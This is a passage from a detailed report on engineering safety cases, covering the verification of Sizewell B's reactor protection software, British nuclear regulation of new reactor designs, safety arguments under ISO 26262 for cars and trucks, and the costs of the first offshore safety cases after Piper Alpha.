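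In January 1993, while this work was under way, the British Computer Society's task force on safety-critical software wrote an open letter to the inspectorate. *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993) reported that the task force thought it unsatisfactory to depend on every item in a 100,000-line program. The task force also saw gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification and suggested upgrading the secondary system. Roy White, a Nuclear Electric manager, replied that the overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly.

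White was right that a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands allows for some mistakes. For common faults, the secondary system would also have to fail before the reactor lost its protection. But for the rarest faults, the case relied on the primary system alone, so a more capable secondary system would have helped most there.

### Checking what was on the chips

MALPAS had analysed the source code, the version programmers write and read. A program called a compiler translates source code into the binary instructions a computer runs. At Sizewell B, these instructions were stored on permanent memory chips. A mistake in the compiler could therefore put a fault on the chips even if the source code was perfect.

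*Demonstrating Equivalence of Source Code and PROM Contents* (Pavey and Winsborrow, 1993) describes a largely automated method that two Nuclear Electric engineers developed to look for such faults. Reconstructing the original source code from the binary was impossible, so the team translated both into the language that MALPAS used. For each statement in the source code, they derived the result it should produce. MALPAS then checked whether the corresponding instructions from the chip produced that result.

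According to Ulbrich, the comparison found 11 discrepancies, one of which was a serious fault in the compiler. Nuclear Electric did not officially publish these results, which became known through a leak, so outsiders cannot examine what the fault would have done. If the account is accurate, the comparison was justified, because even a flawless analysis of the source code could not have found that fault.

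The comparison had weaknesses. MALPAS treated all whole numbers alike, although a computer stores them in spaces of different sizes. The number 300, for example, does not fit in an 8-bit space, which holds nothing above 255. Engineers had to add this distinction by hand where it mattered, and they also had to match some chip instructions to the source code by hand. Because both the source code analysis and the chip comparison relied on MALPAS, a fault in the tool could have weakened both.

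### Fifty-five thousand simulated emergencies

To run the program, which neither analysis did, Nuclear Electric used a representative set of the primary system's equipment and a test rig from Rolls-Royce and Associates, as Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, explain. The testers ran about 55,000 randomly generated cases. Such tests exercise the software, the compiler's output and the hardware together, so they can expose faults in how these interact, but they cover only a sample of the situations that could arise.

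The number of tests sets a limit on what engineers can conclude. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of demands, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 99 per cent confidence, *n* has to be large enough to bring this chance down to 1 per cent:

*n* = ln(0.01) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 4.6 ÷ *p*

For 50 per cent confidence, the corresponding number is about 0.69 ÷ *p*.

| Failure probability per demand | Tests without failure for 50% confidence | Tests without failure for 99% confidence |
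|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 700 | about 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 7,000 | about 46,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 7 million | about 46 million |

A system that failed on average once in 1,000 demands would have only a 1 per cent chance of passing 4,600 tests. The probability that a system which passed is good enough also depends on what engineers believed before the tests, so it is not necessarily 99 per cent.

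If each test took ten minutes, one rig would need about 320 days for 46,000 tests and almost 900 years for 46 million. Tests therefore cannot directly support the figure of 1 in 10 million for Sizewell B's two systems together. That figure depends on the argument that the systems fail independently. Operating experience would accumulate even more slowly than tests, since a reactor with ten real demands a year would take 460 years to reach 4,600.

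The calculation also rests on several assumptions, most of which appear in ONR's guidance:

- The simulated emergencies occur in the same proportions as real ones.
- Every test starts with the system in the same state, and no test affects another.
- The equipment has the same configuration as the equipment in the plant.
- The testers can reliably tell a correct response from a wrong one.
- The software does not change during or after the tests.

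The first assumption is especially hard to check. Suppose one real emergency in 500 is of a kind the simulator never produces, and the protection system always fails to recognise that kind. The system would pass any number of simulated tests and still fail once in 500 demands.

Under the last assumption, engineers who correct a fault found in testing must restart the count of failure-free tests from zero. The corrected program is a new program, so the earlier successes are no longer direct evidence about it.

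If Sizewell B's system had passed all 55,000 tests, and the assumptions held, the result would have supported a failure probability of about 1 in 12,000 with 99 per cent confidence. Ulbrich gives the number of tests but not the number of failures, so the total alone is not much evidence of how reliable the system was.

### The reliability claim

Published accounts give different figures for the primary system. Ulbrich gives 1 in 10,000 as a design requirement, while ONR gives 1 in 1,000 in its description of how the operator justified the two systems together. Most likely, Nuclear Electric first aimed for 1 in 10,000 and the inspectorate finally accepted a claim of 1 in 1,000, but neither account describes such a change.

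An operator can have a sound reason to claim lower reliability for its software. Littlewood and colleagues describe using the plant's risk calculation to find the minimum reliability the software needs, much as Melville and Dickens did for offshore equipment. If a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 keeps the risk tolerable, the operator does not have to prove 1 in 10,000. But for rare faults that only the primary system covers, claiming 1 in 1,000 makes the calculated accident frequency ten times higher.

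In 1998 the study group recommended recording the lessons of Sizewell B's licensing in as much detail as possible "whilst the collective memory remains fresh". A clear public history of the reliability claim would have helped later designers decide how much to rely on their own software.

### Overseas designs in British assessment

Companies that want to build a new type of reactor in Britain can now have the design assessed before seeking permission for a particular site. ONR and the Environment Agency carry out this Generic Design Assessment in steps. In the UK HPR1000 assessment, which began in 2017, inspectors first examined the main safety claims, then the arguments for them and finally the evidence. ONR gives a successful design an acceptance confirmation, but the future operator still needs a site licence and a site-specific safety case.

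The independence problem arose early with the EPR, a large pressurised water reactor from the French company AREVA. In November 2009 the British, French and Finnish nuclear regulators said in a joint statement that its control and safety systems were too complex and too closely connected. A control system runs the reactor in normal operation, and a safety system protects it if control fails. If the two share equipment or data, one fault could both start an accident and disable the protection against it.

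The British version of the EPR gained a non-computerised safety system, which appears alongside two software platforms in AREVA NP and EDF's pre-construction safety report (*PCSR*). This brought the design closer to the arrangement at Sizewell B. An overseas design with a developed protection system could therefore still need a substantial addition to meet British expectations.

The UK HPR1000, a Chinese design, included a hardware-based secondary system that ONR considered different enough from the rest. The design's main difficulty was with FirmSys, a computer platform that the designers needed to show met the highest safety class. According to ONR's *Step 4 Assessment of Control and Instrumentation for the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022), the companies behind the design had identified significant shortfalls in the evidence that FirmSys's makers had developed it to the required standard. ONR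 also found that the requirements for all the control and protection systems were unclear and hard to trace.

These findings meant that the companies could not yet show that FirmSys had been developed well enough, not that it would fail. ONR accepted their programme for closing the gap and recommended confirming the design from a control and instrumentation perspective, with 24 findings for a future operator to resolve. Relying on promised work was less risky here than it had been offshore, because nobody was yet running a British reactor that depended on the missing evidence. However, a future operator could find the work difficult if the original developers had not kept suitable records.

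### Current practice

ONR's guidance divides the argument for safety software into two "legs". The first, production excellence, covers everything from the specification to the factory tests. The second consists of checks on the finished product by people independent of its supplier. Both legs must be sound, although extra strength in one may reduce what is required of the other. EDF Energy (2024) selects its independent checks from a list that includes static analysis, commissioning tests, maintenance records and a review of the software tools.

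If the independent checks reveal many faults, the operator has to correct them, re-examine the development process to find out whether similar mistakes occurred elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the checks to restore confidence. If a review of the development process finds weaknesses, the operator has to compensate with extra work aimed at them. Ordinary independent checks do not count as this extra work unless they are suitably different from it.

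ONR lets an operator claim no better than one failure in 10,000 demands for a single computer-based safety system, the same limit that Littlewood and colleagues reported in 1998. Below the highest class, the limits are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. An operator that needs better than 1 in 10,000 should normally add a simple hardware-based system. ONR may accept two different computer-based systems as a special case, but it still considers how to demonstrate their independence an open question.

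ONR now normally expects several techniques used at Sizewell B. For systems in the highest safety class, it expects rigorous analysis of the source code and a check of the machine code against the specification. It also gives 12 months as an example of how long a complete reactor safety system should run on site before active commissioning. Statistical testing, the method behind the 46,000-test calculation, is "highly recommended", but it only supplements the main argument, which rests on engineering quality and analysis.

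Hinkley Point C, which has two EPRs under construction, uses the same combination. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reports that the engineering company Atkins would analyse the protection software in the largest formal proof yet done with MALPAS. This independent assessment has to come before fuel loading, according to Power Technology. The operator's 2017 plan also included 50,000 statistical tests on the final software, according to *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*, the University of Bristol's account of its own research's influence. If the software passed every test, the results would support a claim, with 99 per cent confidence, that its probability of failure is slightly below 1 in 10,000.

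Those tests have to wait for the final release, but the earlier versions need testing too. ONR's *inspection of factory acceptance testing of the protection system* (2021) reports that in 2021 the operator reclassified its first round of factory tests as "debugging" and based no safety claims for the application software on them. The inspector still expected the testers to follow the procedures for a system in the highest safety class, because faults found in that round would shape the next version and so affect the evidence of production excellence. By June 2024, ONR (2024) considered the arrangements for functional testing of version 2 appropriate.

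New plants also contain many small instruments with their own software, such as sensors that process a measurement before sending it on. Operators often buy these ready-made, and the manufacturer may not want to hand over the source code. ONR expects the operator to make reasonable efforts to obtain it and to justify any failure to do so. Statistical testing can be done without the source code, which is one reason interest in the method is growing. The University of Bristol reports that in earlier research on turret-control software, statistical tests found every fault that standard testing had found, and some that it had missed.

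## Turning ISO 26262 documents into an argument

Offshore and nuclear operators largely had to work out for themselves what a safety case should contain. Car makers had more help because ISO 26262 lists the work products that a development project must produce. But a company can produce them all without anyone writing down why they show that the vehicle is safe.

ISO 26262 defines a safety case as an argument that the safety requirements for a system are complete and that evidence from the work products satisfies them. According to *Managing an ISO 26262 Safety Case* (2016), the standard gives no practical guidance on how to develop this argument or how an assessor should evaluate it. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate add in *The Role of Architectural Model Checking in Conducting Preliminary Safety Assessment* that the definition links the evidence to the requirements, whereas most definitions link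 it to a statement of what counts as safe enough. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the engineers chose the right requirements.

### From hazard to work product

Engineers begin by defining the item, which is ISO's word for a system or group of systems that provides a function of the vehicle, such as propulsion. They look for hazards that the item could cause by malfunctioning and combine each one with a driving situation to get a hazardous event. Unwanted acceleration is a hazard, and unwanted acceleration while the car creeps past pedestrians is a hazardous event. The engineers rate each event on three scales:

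- severity, from 0 to 3, for how badly it could hurt people;
- exposure, from 0 to 4, for how often the vehicle is in that situation;
- controllability, from 0 to 3, for how hard it is for the driver or others to avoid the harm.

The ratings determine the event's automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which runs from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). The standard gives the levels in a table, but adding the three ratings produces the same answer when each is at least 1. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. Below 7, the company's ordinary quality management is enough.

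For each hazardous event, the engineers write a safety goal, such as a limit on unwanted acceleration. They then use the goal to derive functional safety requirements. These state what the vehicle's systems must do, but not which technology they will use. Technical safety requirements specify how the electronics will do it, and a final set of requirements covers individual hardware and software components. The project team must also produce evidence at each level, such as a report on integration tests.

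A higher ASIL calls for more rigorous methods, though the standard leaves companies some choice. Jaradat and colleagues report that it highly recommends inspecting software designs from ASIL B upwards. It recommends formal verification, a mathematical check of the design, less strongly and only at ASIL C and D. Finally, an audit checks whether the project followed the required processes, and a functional safety assessment judges whether the item is safe.

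### A limit on unwanted acceleration

In *Safety Cases and Their Role in ISO 26262 Functional Safety Assessment* (2013), Birch, Rivett and colleagues use the example of an electric car that accelerates by itself among pedestrians. They rate the event 2 for severity, 3 for exposure and 3 for controllability, which makes it ASIL B. Their safety goal is that the car's acceleration must not exceed what the driver asked for by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than one second.

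To achieve this, two independent sensors measure the position of the accelerator pedal, and the controller compares their readings. The controller also compares the torque it requests with the pedal position, and the power inverter compares the electricity it supplies with the controller's request. If any check finds an error, the electronics limit the output to a safe value.

A company would normally have an analysis of how each part can fail, a database of requirements, and test reports showing that the car meets the goal. None of these explains why the goal is strict enough. Excess acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared for one second adds about 5 kilometres an hour to the car's speed and moves it 75 centimetres further than the driver intended. Read literally, the goal also permits an excess of 5 metres per second squared for 0.9 seconds, which adds 16 kilometres an hour and 2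 metres, so the car could pass every test and still hit someone.

Birch and colleagues argue that the engineers should write down the missing reason, which here is that a driver can stop the car before it reaches a pedestrian as long as the unwanted acceleration stays below the limit. Controllability would then improve from 3 to 0, and the remaining risk would need no special safety requirements. An assessor could challenge that claim, for example by asking for trials with ordinary drivers. If nobody writes the reason down, the assessor has to guess it.

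The same goal could rest on a different reason in another design. Engineers might limit the car's speed after a fault so that it never gets into the dangerous situation. That reduces exposure without changing controllability, so it needs different evidence. Birch and colleagues see little value in merely copying the standard's chain of goals and requirements into a safety case, because the chain is the same for every vehicle. They want most of the effort to go into the reasons specific to each product.

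### The fuel gauge study at Scania

In *Industrial Experiences of Building a Safety Case in Compliance with ISO 26262* (2012), Dardar, Gallina and colleagues applied the standard to an existing system at Scania, the Swedish truck maker. The system estimates the fuel level, shows it on a gauge and lights a warning lamp when it is low. If the gauge reads too high, a truck can run out of fuel in heavy traffic and lose its power steering as it stops.

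One computer, the Coordinator, estimates the fuel level from a float in the tank and the engine computer's figure for fuel consumption. A third computer runs the dashboard. ISO 26262 did not yet apply to heavy trucks, but the researchers expected it to by 2016.

The team studied the system, the standard and Scania's development process, and interviewed employees who had worked on the system. It then compared the evidence that ISO 26262 required with what the company had.

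| Part of the chain | What the team found | What the team added |
|---|---|---|
| System definition | Descriptions of the system and its links with other systems | Nothing |
| Hazards | An analysis of how each function could fail | A second search for hazards, and the ASILs |
| Requirements | Requirements at several levels of detail | Safety goals, and the safety requirements derived from them |
| Design | Block diagrams | A more formal design model, a fault tree, and mechanisms for handling faulty signals |
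| Testing | Simulated drives up and down hills, tests of the computers separately and together, and a formal check of some requirements | Nothing |
| Links | Tables connecting requirements with tests | Tables connecting hazards, goals, requirements and design |

Scania had tested the system thoroughly and could trace each test to a requirement, but it had no record connecting the requirements to the hazards. An engineer could confirm that the software met a requirement but could not tell which accident that requirement was meant to prevent. The second search found no new hazards, so Scania's original analysis seems to have been sound, whereas many offshore companies had overlooked whole types of explosion.

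The mechanisms for faulty signals were the only addition that might have directly made trucks safer. Dardar and colleagues say the design now included them, but they don't say whether Scania changed the software in its vehicles.

Some evidence was hard to find because nobody had documented it, and some because the people who had it did not realise that it counted as evidence. The team recommended training staff to recognise evidence so that they could supply it quickly when a safety specialist asked. The team also found that Scania had no systematic way to keep the links between documents up to date. The standard requires almost 100 work products, so the safety case for even a simple system is complicated.

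The published argument covers only the hazard analysis, and the team did not present it as a complete safety case. Its process claim is that people in the right roles carried out the right steps, and its product claim is that the analysis dealt properly with the hazards of this system. The team had not worked out what level of risk was acceptable and proceeded as if someone had already defined it.

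Three pieces of evidence support both the process claim and the product claim. That is reasonable, since a hazard report can show both that somebody did the analysis and what they found. But the process claim only needs the report to exist, while the product claim also needs its contents to be right. Dardar and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the two arguments separate, although they found it hard to avoid repeating evidence.

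### One safety goal, from the hazard to the code

Two other papers give more of the safety requirements for the same Scania system. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat's *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases* gives the hazard, its ASIL and two safety goals. Westman and Nyberg's *A Reference Example on the Specification of Safety Requirements using ISO 26262* traces a safety goal to the program code, with some details changed to protect the product. The papers describe slightly different versions of the system, but together they let a reader follow the whole chain from the hazard to the code.

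| Step | What the engineers wrote | What the argument still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The truck is short of fuel and the driver does not know | A justified definition of safe enough |
| Integrity level | ASIL C | The three ratings behind it |
| Safety goal | When the parking brake is off, the gauge reads less than the true volume, or drops below zero to signal a fault | A reason to believe the driver will notice and act in time |
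| Functional requirement | The Coordinator sends the dashboard a figure below the true volume, or an error code | Proof that the safety margin covers the sensor's error |
| Assumptions | The driver does not refuel with the parking brake off, the float is accurate to within 10%, and the fuel consumption figure to within 1% | Evidence from outside the Coordinator that each one holds |
| Software requirement | The program converts a normal sensor voltage to a fuel level and treats any other voltage as an error | Evidence that a broken sensor gives an abnormal voltage |

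Jaradat and colleagues define safe enough as a failure probability of no more than 1.5 in 1,000, but they don't say what period it covers. If it applies to each journey, a truck that makes 500 journeys a year could average three failures every four years. If it applies to a ten-year working life, the yearly rate is 5,000 times lower.

The missing ratings also matter. Only three combinations of ratings give ASIL C, and each has one rating a step below its maximum. Without the ratings, a reader cannot tell whether the engineers thought drivers had some chance of controlling a stalled truck, the situation was less common, or people would probably survive. Each judgement would need different evidence.

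The engineers wrote the safety goal so that the gauge could show less fuel than the tank held, but never more. Meeting this seemingly cautious goal may not prevent the accident, which also depends on how the driver responds to the gauge. A driver who learns that there is always more fuel than the gauge shows may start to ignore it.

The two papers' requirements also conflict. Westman and Nyberg assume that the float can be wrong by 10 per cent in either direction. If that means 10 per cent of a full tank, a float could read 40 per cent when the tank is 30 per cent full. The program would have to subtract more than 10 to make sure that the gauge shows less than 30. On another truck, the float might read 20 per cent for the same amount of fuel, and the gauge would then show less than 10. Jaradat and colleagues, however, require the gauge to stay within 5 per cent of the true volume. The program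 cannot guarantee both with such an inaccurate float, so an engineer combining the requirements would need more accurate sensors, a way to calibrate each one, or a looser limit.

Westman and Nyberg write the assumption about refuelling as an equation in which the tank loses fuel exactly as fast as the engine burns it. They make the driver responsible for this, because the driver can avoid refuelling with the brake off. But the equation also fails if the tank leaks, which no driver can rule out, and a leak is one of the times when an accurate gauge matters most.

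The software can detect a cut wire if the voltage leaves the normal range, but a float stuck at 60 per cent still produces a normal voltage as the tank empties. The software can then meet its own requirement, yet the fuel gauge will show the driver the wrong level unless another check detects the fault.

Westman and Nyberg deserve credit for writing these assumptions down, because readers could not otherwise question them. Their method states each component's requirements and the assumptions about its surroundings under which it must meet them. Where possible, each assumption is linked to a requirement on another component that ensures it holds. These links stop at the driver, the tank and other physical parts, for which the software engineers could not supply the evidence themselves.

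Jaradat, Graydon and Bate used formal verification to support the timing part of the argument. In their model, the Coordinator runs five groups of tasks every 10 milliseconds and allows them 7 milliseconds in total. The check confirmed that each group would finish before its deadline and that data would reach the tasks that needed it. The check left out the shared database through which the real tasks exchange data, and the time allowances still needed testing on the finished software.

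They also left undeveloped the claim that a mathematical filter correctly smooths out the effect of fuel sloshing around the tank. The strongest evidence therefore concerned whether the fuel estimate arrived on time, although a wrong estimate is more likely to mislead a driver than a late one. They acknowledged these limits, and writing the argument early had shown them what to check later.

### Reasons that existed only in engineers' heads

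The nine engineers and researchers who wrote the electric car example worked for a university, consultancies, suppliers and a car maker. According to Birch and colleagues, manufacturers typically received a long list of requirements and work products from a project. They could trace the requirements to the safety goals but had little basis for judging whether the requirements would achieve those goals. They had to ask the engineers, and often learned that nobody had written down the important reasons. In the same discussions, they found assumptions that somebody should have checked or turned into requirements.

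Assessors had a similar problem. In the first assessments under the standard, they examined only work products and processes, so they spent a long time searching documents and interviewing people to find out why the design was safe. Birch and colleagues suggest reviewing the reasons for each safety goal before engineers design the electronics. An early review would have helped with the 1.5-metre limit, because changing a number in a safety goal is cheaper than redesigning an inverter.

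They also criticise the safety cases that companies did write. Many concentrated on process, and the worst were bulky documents that restated the standard in another form. Others repeated information available elsewhere, used diagrams where a table would have been clearer, or left out their own limitations. These criticisms come from the group's professional experience. They do not say how many cases had each problem, so their account is better evidence that the problems existed than of how common they were.

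Earlier interviews suggest that some of these difficulties were predictable. Törner's *On Hazard Identification and Safety Cases In the Automotive Domain* records ten issues with safety cases and as many as 85 requirements for them, most of which concerned efficiency. Dardar and colleagues summarise a related study at three vehicle manufacturers, whose staff expected more work, doubted that they could get all the necessary information, and lacked experience of writing safety cases. They also expected to keep all their existing documents and add the safety case to them.

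Dardar and colleagues cite another group that had applied a draft of the standard, including at a German car manufacturer. In that group's experience, companies tended to adopt the documents first and change how they worked later. They focused on managing the paperwork, yet still struggled to keep documents consistent when several contained the same information. Engineers often linked documents by typing in reference numbers, which could become incorrect whenever a document changed.

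### Compliance as evidence

Some specialists give compliance more weight. Martin, Krammer and colleagues write in *Process- and Product-based Lines of Argument* that process audits and safety assessments confirm both that a product complies with the standards and that it is safe, though they propose arguing about process and product together. Treating compliance as evidence is reasonable. Kelly described a detailed rule as a safety argument that somebody else has already made. Specialists from across the industry agreed on many such rules for ISO 26262, and one company's engineers are unlikely to think of all of them.

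Process evidence also covers faults that tests can miss. A truck maker, like the operator of Sizewell B, cannot run enough tests to rely on them alone. When Dardar and colleagues worked on the fuel gauge, evidence about the product seemed more important at first, but they realised that they could not trust a test report without knowing how the testers had worked.

An explicit argument can also be wrong. A well-written explanation might persuade an assessor to accept a weak design, whereas a checklist at least requires the company to do the tests. Birch and colleagues admit that automotive safety cases are as prone to fallacies as those in other industries. They also keep process claims in their own argument, so they disagree with the supporters of compliance mostly about where engineers should put their effort.

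Compliance is most useful as evidence where the standard specifies what the engineers must do, such as inspecting the software design, and less useful where it leaves the decision to them. No clause sets the limit on unwanted acceleration at 1.5 metres per second squared or the accuracy of a fuel gauge at 5 per cent. The company has to choose these numbers, and it can follow the rules for recording them and still choose wrongly. Compliance is therefore good evidence that the engineers worked carefully but much weaker evidence that they chose the right safety goals.

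### When suppliers hold the evidence

A car maker buys many of its electronic systems from suppliers. Neither the car maker nor a supplier can write the complete argument alone, because the car maker knows how the whole vehicle behaves while the supplier knows how its own component can fail. ISO 26262 requires them to make a development interface agreement, which sets out who will do each safety activity and which work products they will exchange.

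Birch and colleagues suggest dividing the argument in the same way. The car maker writes it from the hazards down to the functional safety requirements, and the supplier continues it down to the hardware and software. This only works if what the suppliers show is enough to meet the car maker's requirements. Suppose the maker of the electric car allows one second to detect a faulty torque and remove it. One supplier's controller detects the fault within 0.6 seconds, and another's inverter cuts the torque 0.5 seconds later. Both meet their own specifications, but the car can take 1.1 seconds and miss its safety goal.

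An agreement to exchange documents might not reveal this problem, because the suppliers could deliver everything they had promised and each test report would show a pass. To find it, somebody at the car maker has to add up the times. Suppliers may also be reluctant to hand over detailed evidence that contains trade secrets, in which case the car maker may have to rely on a summary or on an independent assessor who has seen the originals.

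Suppliers often start work before they have a customer. A company may begin designing an engine controller for future emissions rules years before any car maker is involved. It has to assume which vehicle the controller will go into, which hazards matter and what the safety goals will be. ISO 26262 calls such a product a safety element out of context. The supplier can write a sound argument for it, but the argument applies to a real car only if that car matches those assumptions.

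The car maker therefore has to compare each assumption with its vehicle and resolve any mismatch, either by changing something or by providing the extra risk reduction itself. Birch and colleagues think a structured argument makes the assumptions easier to find. In the fuel gauge example, a supplier of engine computers would need to know that the Coordinator's design assumes a fuel consumption figure accurate to within 1 per cent. If the supplier had designed for 3 per cent because it expected drivers to use the figure only to save fuel, its component would make the gauge less reliable even when working as designed.

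Dittel and Aryus (2010) addressed this division of work before ISO published the standard. They gave a practical example of how to develop and manage a large part of an ISO 26262 safety case, including the interfaces between car maker and supplier. Like the Scania study, their example covered only part of a case, and companies rarely publish a whole one.

### The standard in 2026

The second edition, published in December 2018 (ISO, 2018), is the one in force in December 2026. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3*, this edition added requirements for trucks and buses, so a new fuel gauge for a Scania truck now falls within its scope. It also states more detailed objectives and bases audits and assessments on them. This seems to address part of the criticism, since an assessor who asks whether a project achieved an objective has to check more than whether a document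 exists.

ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262. DIN's *Road vehicles* says work on Part 2, which covers the management of functional safety, began in October 2024. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which includes the rules for work shared between companies, so voting should end in early January 2027 (ISO, 2026). The draft of Part 10, which ISO put to a ballot on the same day, explains the standard's concepts but contains no requirements. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the final version would not appear before 2027.

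The draft exempts systems that are already on sale or under development when ISO publishes the new edition, but it covers later changes to them. Car makers therefore face no deadline like the offshore one of 1993. But vehicles with older safety arguments, or none, can stay on the road for many years.

### Vehicles without a driver

The argument for the electric car relied on a driver who could brake. A driverless car has no driver to do this, so its developer has to give most malfunctions the worst controllability rating or show that the car can stop safely by itself. RISE's *ESPLANADE Public Report* (2020), about a research project on safety arguments for automated vehicles, explains that the automated driving system has complete control when it is active. Driving safely is then part of the system's function, so the safety case has to cover how it drives.

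ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and explicitly excludes how well a system performs when everything works as designed. A driverless car might have no faults in its cameras, computers or code and still mistake a pedestrian for a shadow. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from such functional shortcomings. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* describes the two standards as insufficient for the higher levels of automation, partly because machine learning behaves probabilistically.

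The paper recommends adding two more standards, UL 4600 and ISO 5083. UL 4600 is built around a safety case, in which reasoning connects claims about the vehicle, its infrastructure and the development process to the evidence. This is the explicit argument that Birch and colleagues found missing from many ISO 26262 projects. ISO 5083 covers the design and testing of automated driving systems.

A developer of driverless cars also has to choose the conditions in which the car may drive, known as its operational design domain. A safety case for dry city streets does not cover a snowy motorway, and the developer has to show that the car can detect when it is leaving the conditions the evidence covers.

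Much of that evidence comes from simulation, because engineers can't wait for every rare situation to happen on a road. In November 2026, *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* in Highways News reported that ISO had released a standard for showing that virtual tests are trustworthy enough to support a safety evaluation. Offshore engineers had needed something similar for their explosion models.

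Outsiders still have few complete examples to study. Sivakumar (2024) reviewed research on safety assurance and identified critical areas that lacked full safety cases. She then wrote one for a machine-learning component of an autonomous vehicle. Other engineers can use such a case as a model for structuring an argument, but it covers only one component, so it cannot establish that the whole vehicle is safe.

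China is moving towards compulsory checks of safety documents. In June 2026, *事关自动驾驶系统安全 相关国标进一步征求意见* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that the near-final draft of a mandatory standard for automated driving included an inspection of the system's safety file as well as tests of its performance. The draft proposed a start date of 1 July 2027. The government released the standard in August, according to *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (China Daily, 2026). If the final text keeps the inspection, developers selling in China will have to satisfy more than their own assessors. ISO 26262 has never required car makers to do that.

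## What the first cases cost

The fullest cost figures for early safety cases come from the North Sea. HSE commissioned researchers at Aberdeen University to estimate the cost of the 1992 Regulations to the offshore industry, and published the results in its 1995 evaluation. The researchers estimated that companies would spend £1.19 billion to £1.36 billion complying with the Regulations by the end of 1995. They put all the extra safety spending since Piper Alpha, including this, at £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion. Both estimates are in 1995 prices.

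### What counted as a cost of the Regulations

The researchers chose companies of different sizes and nationalities, and HSE had no say in the selection. Twenty-one took part, of which 16 were oil and gas companies and five owned mobile rigs. A senior finance or safety manager from each company gave an interview and had several weeks to fill in a form. The researchers kept the answers anonymous to encourage frankness. All the oil companies and three of the rig owners supplied usable figures. Three smaller companies were too busy to take part, so the results are weakest for small operators.

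The researchers counted only spending beyond normal operations and tried to divide it by cause. Companies did some of the work straight after the disaster, before Cullen reported, some because of his report or other new rules, and the rest to comply with the Safety Case Regulations. The largest item excluded from the safety case total was emergency shutdown valves, which stop a pipeline from feeding a fire on the platform. Separate regulations had required these since 1989, and the 19 companies spent £465 million on them between 1988 and 1992.

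Many managers told the researchers that the causes were very difficult to separate. A company that built a refuge in 1994 might have been following Cullen's recommendation, the Regulations or its own plans. In 1991, before the Regulations existed, BP was expecting to spend an extra £50 million on safety measures for its new Miller platform, according to Oil & Gas Journal.

The 19 companies reported £1.85 billion of extra spending since 1988, and the researchers attributed £1.02 billion of it to the Regulations. That is slightly more than the £971 million total in their breakdown of spending for 1992 to 1995. The difference is probably spending on earlier work that companies needed for compliance, since the researchers had set out to include it. If so, they treated nearly all the spending in the later period as a cost of the Regulations, even though companies might have done some of the work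 anyway.

The extrapolation to companies outside the sample matters less. The 19 companies account for 78 to 89 per cent of the estimated industry total.

### Writing the cases and changing the platforms

The table gives the £971 million in the prices of the year when companies spent it or expected to.

| Spending by 19 companies, 1992–1995 | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing safety cases | 134.5 | 14% |
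| Physical changes: temporary refuges | 201.7 | 21% |
| Physical changes: moving or separating the accommodation | 120.5 | 12% |
| Physical changes: shutdown valves and subsea isolation | 77.5 | 8% |
| Physical changes: gas detection | 69.7 | 7% |
| Physical changes: fire protection, firefighting and evacuation | 69.9 | 7% |
| Physical changes: other | 240.3 | 25% |
| Internal costs, such as management systems and training | 56.7 | 6% |

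Physical changes cost £779.6 million, 80 per cent of the total and almost six times as much as preparing the cases. A third of the money went on refuges and accommodation. The accommodation work cost about £40 million in each of three years, which suggests a few very large projects.

Permit-to-work systems were important in the Piper Alpha disaster, but improving them cost only £4.9 million. Managers generally told the researchers that changes in management and organisation had done more for safety than the physical work. The amount spent on an item is therefore a poor guide to how much it improved safety.

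The survey undercounted the time of senior staff. Only six oil companies included it, and the researchers estimated that the missing time cost about £100 million. Even if all of that were counted as preparation, the physical changes would still have cost more than three times as much as preparation.

Other omissions make the cost of the physical work look too low. Spending on cases for existing installations peaked at £41 million in 1993, and companies expected it to fall to £9 million in 1995. They still expected to spend £275 million on physical changes that year. The table leaves out later bills for improvements that companies had promised but not finished. Part of the 1995 spending was a projection because the researchers were collecting data during that year.

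Shell reported an even wider gap. Each of its 29 safety cases was 300 or 400 pages long and cost £1 million to £1.5 million, while the resulting work averaged about £20 million per installation. At that rate, Shell's physical changes would come to about £580 million, three-quarters of the total reported by all 19 companies in the survey. The survey was anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell whether Shell took part. Shell's average may also include work planned for after 1995, or work that the researchers would have classed as normal business.

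The industry's trade association, the U.K. Offshore Operators Association (UKOOA), put the cost of a typical case at about £1 million. The survey suggests a lower figure of roughly £0.5 million to £0.6 million for each of the 216 cases for existing installations, if preparation costs outside the sample were in proportion to other spending. The survey figure leaves out management time, which would explain part of the difference.

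These figures are good evidence that changing an old platform costs far more than writing its safety case. They are weaker evidence that the cases exposed £780 million worth of faults, because Cullen had asked for refuges before most companies began writing their cases. HSE's assessors were not responsible for most of the bill either, and companies had probably chosen most of the work themselves. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Complete Safety Improvements* (1995) reported that HSE had required 22 major engineering changes and 694 lesser ones. The most expensive of HSE's twelve published examples cost £8 million. If all 22 major changes had cost that much, the total would have been £176 million, less than a quarter of what the 19 companies spent on physical work.

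The offshore pattern does not hold for every kind of system. Checking the protection software at Sizewell B took 250 person-years, but the main analysis led only to non-critical corrections to the code. Most of the expense lies in showing that the program is right, since a line of code is cheap to change. Moving an offshore accommodation block is expensive even when engineers spot the problem easily.

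### A forecast made late

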